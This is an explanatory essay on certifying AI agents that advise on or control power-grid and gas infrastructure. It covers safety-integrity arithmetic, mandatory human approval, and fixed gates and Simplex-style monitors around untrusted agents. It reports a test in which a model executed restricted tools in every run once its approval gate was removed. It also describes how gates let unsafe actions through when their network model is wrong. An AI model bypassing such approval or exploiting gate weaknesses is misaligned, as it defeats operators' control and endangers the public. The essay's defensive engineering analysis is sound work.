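# Certifying AI agents that recommend actions on critical infrastructure, and the limits of mandatory human approval

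## AI agents in control rooms and the basics of functional safety

An AI agent is software built on a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. It plans steps, uses tools such as simulators and databases, and proposes or carries out actions. Power grids, gas networks and water works run on operational technology, which consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that open valves, switch lines and start pumps. Utilities, grid operators and laboratories have begun to use agents with this technology, mostly to advise a person who then acts.

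Functional safety, an engineering discipline much older than AI agents, covers the part of a plant's safety that depends on a protective system working correctly when needed. Engineers in this field ask which function protects people, how often that function may fail, and what evidence supports the figure. They do not accept the argument that a system is usually right. These questions are hard to answer for an AI agent and for the person who must approve its recommendations. The difficulty depends largely on which systems the agent can access.

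### How close the agents are to the plant

In read-only analysis, an agent explains or summarises, and nothing happens to the equipment unless a person independently decides to act. In recommendation with approval, the agent proposes a specific action and a person, the approver, accepts or rejects it. In direct control, the agent's output goes straight to the equipment without human review. Europe's aviation safety agency uses a similar scale, which *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) applies to industrial plant. It distinguishes AI that assists, AI that collaborates and AI that operates autonomously. The boundaries are somewhat blurred, because an alarm summary that omits the one alarm that mattered can do as much damage as a bad recommendation.

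Most of the AI use at utilities that outsiders can confirm is analysis. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use it to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert quoted there thinks most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. Some uses are closer to the equipment. Grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, according to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*. In a RAND simulation, the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators had AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those with it.

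Nobody seems to have a full list of the AI systems running on critical infrastructure. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days, until mid-November, to file an inventory of every AI use in their operations.

Alarm handling is a typical read-only case. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) includes a flood of 1,000 alarms an hour among its use cases, which helps explain why operators want help. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, has put online a demonstration called aLLarMa, which covers a single substation. The user types a question, and the tool returns a graph, a table and an explanation written by a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. A US national laboratory is developing a broader adviser, eGridGPT, which combines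 language models with simulations of the grid.

GridMind, a research prototype from Argonne National Laboratory, goes further into engineering analysis. A planner agent reads a request in plain English and passes it to specialist agents (Jin, Kim and Kwon, *GridMind*, 2025). One looks for the cheapest generator schedule that respects the network's physical limits. Another removes each network element in turn and checks what overloads. In a standard 118-node test network, for instance, losing the line between nodes 54 and 59 pushes two other lines to 118% and 121% of their ratings. Conventional solvers do all of this arithmetic, not the language model. The software checks that each solution converged, and every number in the reply comes from a stored result.

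All six language models that Jin and colleagues tested succeeded on every run of the scheduling task on that network. That is a good result for the design, though it probably reflects the solvers at least as much as the models. The language model still ranks the outages by importance, using the solver outputs, so the ranking can be wrong even when the numbers are correct. GridMind acts only on a computer model of the grid, so when a user asks it to raise a load to 50 megawatts, no physical load changes.

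### Recommendations that wait for a person

The best-documented trial at a working grid operator is at California's Independent System Operator, which must assess hundreds of outages a day, many of them requests from companies to take a line or a generator out of service. In *ISO 2025 Year in Review*, its chief executive, Mainzer (2025), confirms a pilot that uses language models to help manage planned maintenance requests. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes the software, called Genie, largely in its vendor's words. One agent picks out operational keywords and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and others assemble nightly summaries. In July 2025 operators were testing four agents one at a time because, the vendor said, such systems can hallucinate. The plan was to integrate the pilot into the outage software by December,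 and Mainzer still called it a pilot in his year-end review. Genie's advice concerns documents and past cases, and operators still vet the requests, but a missed conflict between two outages could affect the grid.

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research prototype with a more formal approval step. The prototype is built on a digital twin, a running computer model, of the Greek transmission network. Between the language model and its tools is a gate, which is fixed, non-learned logic that accepts or blocks proposed actions. When the model proposes using one of three restricted tools, the gate suspends execution and issues a single-use token tied to that user, session, tool and exact settings. The operator must confirm through a separate dashboard control; typing "yes" into the chat does not count.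 The token expires after five minutes by default.

Mylonas and colleagues ran a benchmark of 118 tasks three times on each of four language models, 1,416 runs in all, and no restricted tool executed without approval. When they removed the approval gate and its surrounding checks, the main model executed the restricted tool in all 45 runs that should have needed approval, so the protection came from the fixed logic, not the model. This is solid evidence for the gate, but it shows almost nothing about human approval because the test software acted as the operator. The three restricted tools were also only a line-outage simulation and two forecasts, none of which switches any equipment.

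In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs, the model proposed an outage of one line when the request had named two, a small result that deserves more attention than the abstract gives it. The gate was built only to hold proposals for approval as written, and it did so each time, so the approver would have had to notice the missing line.

Other researchers have used language models to propose switching actions, so far only in simulation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) studied wildfire shutoffs, in which a utility de-energises some lines and must decide whether opening up to three more would reduce the damage. They trained a model to imitate an optimiser, then used software to check that each plan had valid syntax, switched only available lines and stayed within the switching limit. Before training, the full power-flow calculation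 failed for the model's plans in half of the scenarios. Training cut this to a single-digit percentage, although a small conventional neural network failed even less often. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are exploring related aids, including for wildfire shutoffs, in the laboratory's own operating centre rather than on a live grid.

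### From advice to direct control

In 2016 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced that neural networks trained on past sensor data were recommending settings for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers in Google's data centres, and operators were applying them. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself. It used current sensor readings to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, then chose the best combination that satisfied its safety constraints. The local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could take over at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules.

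DeepMind said it made the change because operators had learned useful things from the recommendations, but carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. Removing the approval step saved that work. DeepMind also said that it had deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range, giving up some energy savings for reliability. Its researchers later worked with Trane, a maker of building equipment, on live trials of learned control for cooling plants in commercial buildings. Cooling is a relatively safe place to start, since an overheated server hall is expensive but rarely kills anyone.

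On 29 October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa announced that several of its AI agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*). This process uses a solvent called amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw gas. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. Yokogawa connected them through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Cook (2025) gives the savings as 10–15% of amine and steam and about 5% of power, but these are company figures, and Yokogawa said in the announcement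 that the installation was still under detailed evaluation.

None of the Fadhili agents is a chatbot, which fits a common pattern. In joint guidance from December 2025, the US and Australian cyber-security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) place predictive models mostly in the layers near the equipment and language models mostly in business systems.

### Control, protection and the standards

Ordinary control is a loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the value the operator wants. An actuator then moves a valve to reduce the difference, and the sensor reads again. The loop runs continuously, and operators notice fairly soon when it works badly.

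A protective system uses the same kinds of parts for a job that may come up once in several years. In an example from Myklebust and colleagues, pressure sensors on a pressure vessel feed a programmable safety controller, which closes a shutdown valve when the pressure passes a limit. The defined protective action, here closing the valve on high pressure, is called a safety function, and an event that requires it is called a demand.

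Separate sensors, logic and valves cost more than letting the ordinary controller handle both control and protection, but they prevent a single fault from creating a danger and also disabling the defence against it. Control failures are a common source of demands on the protective function. If the controller's sensor sticks at a low reading, for example, the controller opens the valve further to raise a pressure that is already too high. A protective function that relied on the same sensor would receive the same low reading and do nothing. A second benefit of separation, which matters more once agents arrive, is that people can retune and update control systems, as they often do, without having to justify the protective system again after every change.

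A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a safe state is a condition of the plant in which that hazard is absent. A state is safe only with respect to a particular hazard. For example, closing a gas valve ends the danger of excess pressure but may leave a town without heating. The idea is harder to apply to a power grid. In Chehade and Zhu's system, the software does nothing if no proposed plan passes the checks. This is a reasonable default for a recommendation, but it is not a safe state if lines are already overloaded.

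IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and manufacturers use it to develop products. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plant, such as refineries and gas works. It covers a protective system's whole life, from hazard study through design, installation, operation and modification to removal. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level, one of four bands of required reliability. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be part of a safety function only in rare cases, and see more room for it in assisting engineers, for example by classifying equipment failures.

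A functional-safety certificate has a narrow scope. Someone who certifies a pressure sensor attests that a particular model, at a listed hardware and software revision, can perform a defined function up to a stated integrity level, provided that the user follows the conditions in its safety manual, such as those on operating temperature, installation and periodic testing. If the manufacturer changes the software, someone has to assess the change before the certificate can cover the new revision. Certified parts do not guarantee a safe function when combined, so the plant's owner still has to show that the sensor, logic and valve together do what the hazard study requires.

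An agent might be certifiable for a function as specific as "recommends outlet-pressure setpoints within a given range", but not for "assists operators". The configuration would have to include the model version, instructions, tools and data feeds. Swapping the language model, which both GridMind and the Greek prototype allow, would change that configuration. In the Greek tests, overall task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across four models, while the gate's rules held for all of them. On that evidence, the gate looks like a much better candidate for certification than the model.

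### A gas pressure-control station

In a simplified, invented example, a station feeds gas from a high-pressure pipeline into a town's lower-pressure network. A control valve reduces the pressure, and an ordinary controller holds the outlet pressure at a setpoint. Operators in a distant control room can change that setpoint. They might lower it overnight, when the town uses little gas, to reduce leakage, and raise it before a cold morning.

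An AI agent now helps with those changes. It reads pressures, flows and the weather forecast, then displays a recommended setpoint and a short explanation on the operator's screen. The agent cannot move the valve itself, and the control system adopts the new setpoint only if the operator approves it.

The station also has an automatic trip with its own pressure sensor, safety controller and shutdown valve. If the outlet pressure passes a fixed limit, the trip closes the valve, which stays shut until a technician resets it on site. Neither the agent nor the operator in the control room can change the limit.

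The main hazard is excess pressure in the town's pipes, which can cause leaks, fires and explosions in people's homes. The safety function is to close the shutdown valve on high pressure, and the safe state is the closed valve. A demand arises whenever something would push the outlet pressure past the limit. For example, the control valve may jam open, or the controller's sensor may stick. The agent adds another possible cause. It could use a faulty flow reading and recommend a setpoint that is far too high. If the operator finds the explanation plausible and approves the setpoint, the controller will apply it as designed.

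The high-pressure trip does not protect against low pressure. If the agent recommends too low a setpoint on a freezing morning and the operator accepts it, pressure at the far end of the network may fall until appliances go out. Even for excess pressure, the engineers specified the trip before the agent was introduced, so their estimate of how often it would have to act accounted for jammed valves and stuck sensors but not for the agent's errors.

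## Working out how much risk reduction is needed

Someone therefore has to check whether the pressure station's trip is still reliable enough with the agent in place. To do this, they need to know how often dangerous pressure would reach the town without the trip, and how often the people responsible will tolerate it. Dividing the first frequency by the second gives the risk reduction the safeguards must provide, which determines the required integrity level.

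### From a hazard to an integrity level

The work starts with naming the hazard. Specialists usually do this in a workshop, where they go through the plant section by section and pair a quantity such as pressure with a guideword such as "more" or "none". Lundteigen's Norwegian university text, *Functional Safety* (2026), applies the method to a vessel that separates gas from liquid. An outlet valve that closes by mistake could raise the pressure too far and cause an explosion. At the gas station, the same exercise would now cover bad setpoints from the agent as well as equipment faults. The 2003 text of IEC 61511, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), also includes human error in the study.

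Someone then has to decide how often the event may happen. Any answer other than "never" means accepting some deaths if they are rare enough, which is partly why these thresholds are hard to set. Lundteigen says the offshore oil industry's usual limit for losing a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape routes, is 10⁻⁴ a year, or once in 10,000 years. Companies often allow a single hazardous event a tenth of that. Under the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", an owner whose risk is tolerable must still keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The United States sets no number and leaves the judgement to operating companies, according to Kenexis, a consultancy whose president, Ed Marszal, has worked on the American standards committee for these systems since 1994.

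Engineers next estimate how often the event would occur without protection. They give each cause a yearly frequency, drawn from company experience or handbooks of equipment failure rates. They then state how much each existing safeguard, or protection layer, reduces that frequency. A relief valve that fails one time in ten, for example, lets through a tenth of the events. The usual method is layer of protection analysis, which the US Center for Chemical Process Safety developed. It uses a table with one row for each cause. Engineers multiply the figures along each row, then add up the results. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the total as a mitigated event frequency to compare with a target.

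If the total is still too high, a safety function has to reduce it further. In one of Lundteigen's examples, the existing safeguards on a tank reduce overpressure to once in 833 years, but the criterion is once in 10,000 years, so the frequency has to fall by another factor of 12. Adding a function that fails on one demand in twenty reduces it by a factor of 20, to about once in 16,700 years.

That one in twenty is the function's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a protection layer fails when it is needed. Its reciprocal is the risk reduction factor. The four safety integrity levels (SILs) have these limits.

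| Level | Low demand: PFD | Low demand: risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Low demand means less than one demand a year on average, and high demand means one a year or more. In continuous mode, the function runs as part of normal operation. When a value falls exactly on a boundary, Lundteigen takes the stricter level.

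Each level also sets requirements that can't be expressed as a probability, such as how much hardware redundancy the function needs and how its developers write and check the software, and these get stricter as the level rises. Under the 2003 text, process plants should avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is so hard to sustain over the life of a plant. The preferred alternatives are to make the process safer or add another protection layer. Railway signalling, which has fewer other safeguards, does rely on SIL 4 functions.

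### Where a failure probability comes from

A trip rarely has to act, so a broken one can look the same as a working one. Technicians run a proof test every τ hours to reveal dangerous failures. We assume that these failures occur at a constant rate λ and stay hidden until the next test. We also assume that repair is immediate and that the test finds every such failure, although real tests do not.

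Just after a test, the chance that the trip is broken is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. A demand may arrive at any moment between tests, so the useful figure is the average over the whole interval. The chance climbs in a nearly straight line from 0 to λτ, and its average is half the final height:

PFD ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

For example, a single channel (one sensor, one controller and one valve) with λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour has about one hidden failure in 57 years. If it is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the PFD is 2×10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876, which is within SIL 2. On the day before the test, however, the chance that the trip is broken is about 0.0175, which on its own would fall in the SIL 1 band.

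The formula also helps explain why the standards treat frequent demands differently. The frequency of accidents is the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. For this channel, two demands a year would give 0.0175 accidents a year, which equals the channel's failure rate. More demands cannot push accidents above that rate, because each hidden failure can cause only one accident before somebody discovers it. Once demands come much more often than tests, the accident rate depends almost entirely on the failure rate rather than the test interval. The last column of the table therefore uses failures per hour.

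### The arithmetic for the pressure station

The station's figures are invented to illustrate the method. The agent makes 2,000 recommendations a year, five or six a day, and 1 in 10,000 would be dangerous if the control system carried it out. That gives 0.2 demands a year, or one every five years. The tolerable frequency of dangerous overpressure is 10⁻⁴ a year.

If the engineers give the approval step no credit, they assume that every dangerous recommendation reaches the trip. The trip then needs a PFD of 10⁻⁴ / 0.2 = 5×10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. Lundteigen gets the same result for a tank that would overpressure once in five years. If the engineers instead assume that the approver fails to stop one dangerous recommendation in ten, a figure that needs its own evidence, only 0.02 demands a year reach the trip. Its PFD can then be as high as 5×10⁻³, which is SIL 2.

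The assumption about the approver therefore lowers the required integrity level by one, which gives an owner a financial reason to make it. If the approver in fact misses half of the dangerous recommendations, a trip with a PFD of 5×10⁻³ lets through 5×10⁻⁴ events a year, five times the tolerable frequency.

The single channel with yearly tests misses the target even with credit for human approval. Its PFD of 0.00876 is within the SIL 2 range but above the required 0.005, and dangerous overpressure would occur about 1.75×10⁻⁴ times a year. Technicians would have to test the channel at least every 5,000 hours, or roughly every seven months. Without credit for approval, they would have to test it every 500 hours, or about every three weeks. Most owners would probably install a second channel rather than test that often, and the hardware rules for SIL 3 may require one anyway.

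The required PFD also depends on how often the agent makes recommendations. The next table assumes, generously, that the agent's error rate stays the same and that the approver is as careful with 48 recommendations a day as with five.

| Recommendations a year | Dangerous recommendations a year | Trip requirement, no credit for approval | Trip requirement, approval fails one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
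| 2,000 | 0.2 | PFD 5×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | PFD 5×10⁻³ (SIL 2) |
| 4,000 | 0.4 | PFD 2.5×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | PFD 2.5×10⁻³ (SIL 2) |
| 8,760 (hourly) | 0.88 | PFD 1.1×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) | PFD 1.1×10⁻³ (SIL 2) |
| 17,520 (half-hourly) | 1.75 | High demand: 1.1×10⁻⁸ failures per hour (SIL 3) | PFD 5.7×10⁻⁴ (SIL 3) |

Doubling the number of recommendations from 2,000 to 4,000 leaves both integrity levels unchanged, so reviewers who looked only at the levels would find nothing wrong. But a trip that just met the old target now allows overpressure at twice the tolerable frequency. This happens without any change to the trip or the model, because the control room is asking for advice more often. IEC 61511 gives engineers a way to catch this. Under the 2003 text, they must record the assumed sources of demand and the demand rate for each safety function, as well as any credit taken for human intervention. For an agent,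 the record would have to include the assumed number of recommendations, and someone would have to keep comparing it with the actual count.

So far the calculation has counted only demands caused by the agent, which overstates the benefit of approval. Suppose the station's ordinary controller also fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. The approver cannot prevent a failure such as a jammed valve, so the approval credit applies only to the agent's share. Demands on the trip then total 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12 a year, and the required PFD is 8.3×10⁻⁴. Without the credit it is 3.3×10⁻⁴. Both values fall in SIL 3, so approval no longer lowers the required SIL, and it relaxes the required PFD by a factor of 2.5 instead of ten.

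The choice of tolerable frequency matters at least as much. If an owner used the stricter offshore figure of 10⁻⁵ a year, the agent's demands alone would require SIL 4 without credit for human approval, and SIL 3 with it.

### Limits on equipment built outside the standard

The figure of 0.1 failures a year for the controller comes from a limit in IEC 61511, whose current edition dates from 2016 and was amended in 2017 (IEC, 2026). Unless a control system was built to the standard, engineers may not assume that failures that start a dangerous event happen less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. Most companies round this to 0.1 a year.

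Process engineers often complain about this number. In the Kenexis discussion of the clause, Marszal agrees that it is pessimistic, since a small plant with 100 control loops would suffer ten such failures a year. He still defends it because 10⁻⁵ per hour is where SIL 1 begins for continuous operation, so anyone who claims a better figure is claiming SIL 1 performance and should do the work SIL 1 requires. He adds that staff can usually change an ordinary control loop without formal review, which allows human errors that hardware statistics don't include.

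A similar limit applies when the control system acts as a safeguard. According to Kenexis, engineers may credit it with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. They may also count it only a limited number of times. Marszal gives the example of a furnace that heats liquid inside tubes, which can overheat and burst if the flow stops. The control system may respond by cutting the flame to a minimum, and it may also sound an alarm so that an operator steps in. If a failed pump stopped the flow, engineers may credit both responses. If the control system itself caused the loss of flow, they may credit only one, and that response must be sufficiently independent of the original fault.

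The clauses cover control systems in general, and an agent that only advises may not count as part of one. Even so, it would be odd to give an uncertified agent more credit for risk reduction than a conventional controller with decades of operating history. The owner would also struggle to show that the agent was built to the standard. Myklebust and colleagues list data preparation, training and monitoring for drift among the life-cycle phases that existing functional-safety standards do not cover.

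If the limit on failure rates applies, engineers cannot assume fewer than 0.1 dangerous recommendations a year, however accurate the agent is. At 2,000 recommendations a year, that is 1 in 20,000. Even if a vendor had excellent evidence for a rate of one in a million, or 0.002 a year, the engineers would still have to enter 0.1 in the study. An agent may also perform worse than the limit. The agent in the example produces 0.2 dangerous recommendations a year, so the study has to use 0.2.

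An agent used as a checker, perhaps to review setpoints that operators choose themselves, could be credited with a risk reduction of ten at most. Adding more checks would not help much. If the first agent counts as part of the control system and the approver works through that system's screens, the approval step arguably uses the one credit available. A second agent reviewing the first on the same system would then add nothing to the calculation, even if it was useful in practice. These limits do not apply to the separate trip because its builders followed the standard.

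### Whether an agent's errors have a rate

All of this depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, and some engineers would object to giving an agent such a number. Failure rates suit hardware because valves stick and circuits burn out at unpredictable moments, and records from many similar parts show how often. An agent's errors are mostly systematic, meaning that they come from a built-in fault, such as a gap in the training data or a badly worded instruction, and tend to recur in similar circumstances. Some agents also choose their outputs partly at random, but that does not remove the underlying fault. An agent with no severe frosts in its training data might give good advice for ten years and then bad advice throughout a week of severe frost, when the town most needs its gas. The operators could not have predicted this from the agent's average error rate over those ten years.

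The standards partly support this objection. A note in the 2003 text of IEC 61511 states that engineers can assess many systematic causes only qualitatively. IEC 61508 deals with them largely through rules for specifying, designing and checking a system, and it grades the result as "systematic capability", separately from the failure rate. The draft third edition (IEC, 2026) clarifies the difference between that capability and the integrity level a function requires. Voting on the draft is due to close on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication as expected in early 2027. The difficulty is greater for AI because its developers use methods very different from those the standards recommend. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) concludes that other kinds of safety argument will be needed as a result.

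The reply is that a rate can still be meaningful if it refers to a stated population of demands. Even if the agent always responded to a given situation in the same way, situations would still arise with some frequency. If wᵢ is the share of recommendations made in situation i, and pᵢ is the chance that a recommendation in that situation is dangerous, the overall rate is

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of recommendations concern ordinary conditions, where 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, and 1% concern unusual conditions, where 9 in 1,000 are dangerous. The overall rate is almost exactly 1 in 10,000, as in the station example. If a hard winter raises the share of unusual conditions to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 4.6 in 10,000, even though the agent's software has not changed. That means 0.92 demands a year and a required PFD of about 1.1×10⁻⁴, close to SIL 4.

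The reply seems right but incomplete. Engineers need some demand rate to specify the trip, and the demands will occur whether or not anyone estimates their rate. But the rate depends as much on the mix of situations as on the agent, so a vendor's figure of "1 in 10,000" means little unless the owner knows which seasons, operating states and faulty inputs it covers, and which configuration of the agent produced it. A change in any of these is a reason to estimate the rate again. It would also be sensible to use the rate for the worst plausible season instead of the long-run average.

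Multiplying the demand rate by the safeguards' failure probabilities assumes that the safeguards fail independently of the agent's error and of each other, so the result can be wrong even when the demand rate is accurate. The frost that misleads the agent may also freeze the shutdown valve, and a wrong setpoint that looks plausible is harder for the approver to catch. When the demand rate is this uncertain, money is probably better spent on a more reliable trip than on a more precise estimate of the agent's errors, because engineers have much better data on how trips fail.

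## Fixed safety limits around the agent

Engineers can test the pressure station's trip without knowing how the agent works, and they can limit the agent in the same way before the trip has to act. They surround the uncertified agent with a small amount of fixed logic and base the safety claim on that logic, so they do not need to prove anything about the agent's neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this kind of protection during operation because testing before deployment cannot anticipate everything a learned component will encounter. Someone still has to define in advance what counts as unsafe, which is much easier for one gas valve than for a national grid.

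### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, came out of Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) explains the need for it with an anecdote about a factory. Researchers there had found a way to improve the yield with only minor changes to the control software. The line manager refused to install them because the last change had stopped production and the technician who wrote it had left. Simplex lets a plant try new software while older, trusted software stands ready to take over.

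An unverified advanced controller proposes a command, and a monitor predicts where the command would take the plant. If a simple, verified fallback controller could still recover from there, the command goes through. If not, control switches to the fallback. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that the monitor rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and allows the rest, without having to establish whether any command is correct.

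The monitor has to act before the plant reaches its limit, because physical equipment takes time to respond. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback can keep the plant safe from that state onward. Designers commonly shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the plant's state could move before the next check.

Some invented figures show how this would work at the pressure station. The trip acts at 2.4 bar, and the fallback is the ordinary controller with a fixed setpoint of 1.5 bar. The outlet pressure can rise by at most 0.01 bar a second, the control valve takes 20 seconds to close, and the monitor checks every 5 seconds. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback at

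2.4 − 0.01 × (20 + 5) = 2.15 bar

This fallback keeps gas flowing to the town, whereas the trip cuts it off. But the fallback uses the same control valve as the agent's setpoints, so it won't work if the valve jams, and the station still needs the trip.

Sha's examples include an infusion pump that lets a patient in pain ask for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Sha also counts human operators as unverifiable components, which suggests that a control room should limit its approvers' actions as well as its agent's. Another example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the older 747's control laws. The aircraft is supposed to stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

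The guarantee depends on the simple parts working. Sha requires that they run on time, that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt them, and that they work correctly despite those faults. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that the monitor and the fallback must run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one ends the protection. An owner who ran the agent and its monitor on the same computer would have trouble meeting these conditions.

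Some later designs relax the requirement for a verified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace that verification. In its case study, neural network controllers kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands. The approach helps when the only good fallback is hard to verify, but the safety claim then depends more on the checks and the model they use.

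*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) argues that Simplex is hard to apply to language-model agents because they fail when they reason badly or ignore protocols, rather than through hardware faults or explicit logic errors. The objection seems weak when the agent can only propose a setpoint, since 2.3 bar is too high whatever reasoning produced it. It is much stronger for an agent with dozens of tools, because nobody can list the states from which the plant could recover.

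### Shields and operating limits

A safety shield filters an agent's individual actions. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes shields that monitor or correct a controller's actions to enforce rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. At the pressure station, a rule might forbid setpoints above 1.5 bar during the 30 minutes after a technician resets the trip. The shield would reject or change a setpoint that broke the rule, without stopping the agent.

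For an agent that only advises, rejecting an unsafe recommendation with a stated reason is probably safer than correcting it. If the shield changed a proposed 2.3 bar to 1.8, the operator would see an ordinary number and might never learn that the agent had misread something.

Many useful limits are simpler still. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set safe operating bounds, along with thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional systems. The pressure station might use these:

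| Limit | Rule | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Setpoint between 1.2 and 1.8 bar | A misplaced decimal point, such as 18 bar | 1.2 bar on a freezing morning |
| Rate of change | At most 0.1 bar an hour | A jump from 1.2 to 1.8 bar | A slow drift to the wrong setpoint |
| Permitted commands | The agent may propose a setpoint and nothing else | An attempt to reset the trip or change its limit | A permitted setpoint based on a faulty reading |

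An engineer can check these rules almost completely by testing values just inside and just outside each boundary. The rules have to be stored where the agent cannot write to them, and changes to them need the same review as changes to the trip.

The previous section's arithmetic shows roughly how much a gate helps. A gate in the ordinary control system can earn the same tenfold credit as human approval, so the trip again needs a PFD of 8.3×10⁻⁴ once controller failures are included. If the owner instead paid for a separate SIL 2 gate that failed one time in 200, the agent's share of demands would fall to 0.001 a year, but the trip would still need a PFD of 9.9×10⁻⁴. The more expensive gate would make little difference because controller failures would cause most of the remaining demands.

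A simple gate that enforces fixed safety limits is far easier to test than a human approver. It is therefore the better choice if, as is likely, the safety assessment can credit only one safeguard in the control system.

### Checking consequences on a power grid

Fixed ranges work less well on a grid, where opening a line may be harmless at midnight but overload neighbouring lines at noon. Rules about syntax and switching limits, like those in Chehade and Zhu's wildfire study, treat both cases the same, so a safety check on such commands has to predict the effect of each one before allowing it.

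Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, describes a gate that does this. The agent may change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers' load or do nothing. It has no credentials for the equipment, so every command must pass through the gate. The gate first checks the command's format, then applies it to a model of the network in its current state. If x is that state, a the proposed action, f̂(x, a) the predicted result and S the set of safe states, the rule is

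release a only if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S

A state is in S if the network stays connected, no line exceeds its rating, every generator stays within its limits, and the disconnected load stays within set totals. When an action fails the gate's check, the gate sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the action would have broken, and refers the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

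Rafy tested the gate on a standard 14-node network. A random generator, set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time, took the place of a language model under attack. It produced 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A format check let all of them through, a filter for suspicious text let 210 through, and TwinGridShield let none through. TwinGridShield also blocked no safe actions and took well under a millisecond per decision.

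Zero failures in 500 trials is weak evidence of safety on a real grid, as Rafy points out. The same network model both labelled the actions as unsafe and decided whether to release them, so the test mainly confirms that the software follows its own rule. Even without this problem, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.76%, near the weak end of SIL 2. Rafy also proves that no released command can break the encoded limits if every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the model predicts the result exactly.

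That last condition will often fail in practice, so Rafy also tested the gate with an incorrect model. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

| Size of the error | Load measurements wrong by up to this much | True line ratings below the model's by this much |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Some load measurements were too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. The rating errors were more dangerous because they all made the limits too high. If the model allows 100 megawatts on a line that can safely carry only 80, the gate will approve an action that puts 90 on it. The agent may well rely on the same wrong rating, and then its agreement with the gate adds no assurance.

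These figures come from one small network with invented line ratings, and the model leaves out voltage, so they should not be taken as failure rates for a utility. They show that an owner who installs such a gate must also keep its ratings and measurements accurate, and that the safety case should cover this upkeep.

### Limits on tools, steps and approval

Mylonas and colleagues' control-room twin uses a different kind of gate, which enforces procedural rules. Besides holding three tools for operator approval, the software around the model accepts calls only to nine listed tools, checks the settings of each call, and by default stops a request after five steps. It fills in the figures in each answer from stored results, so the model cannot supply its own. These controls add 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

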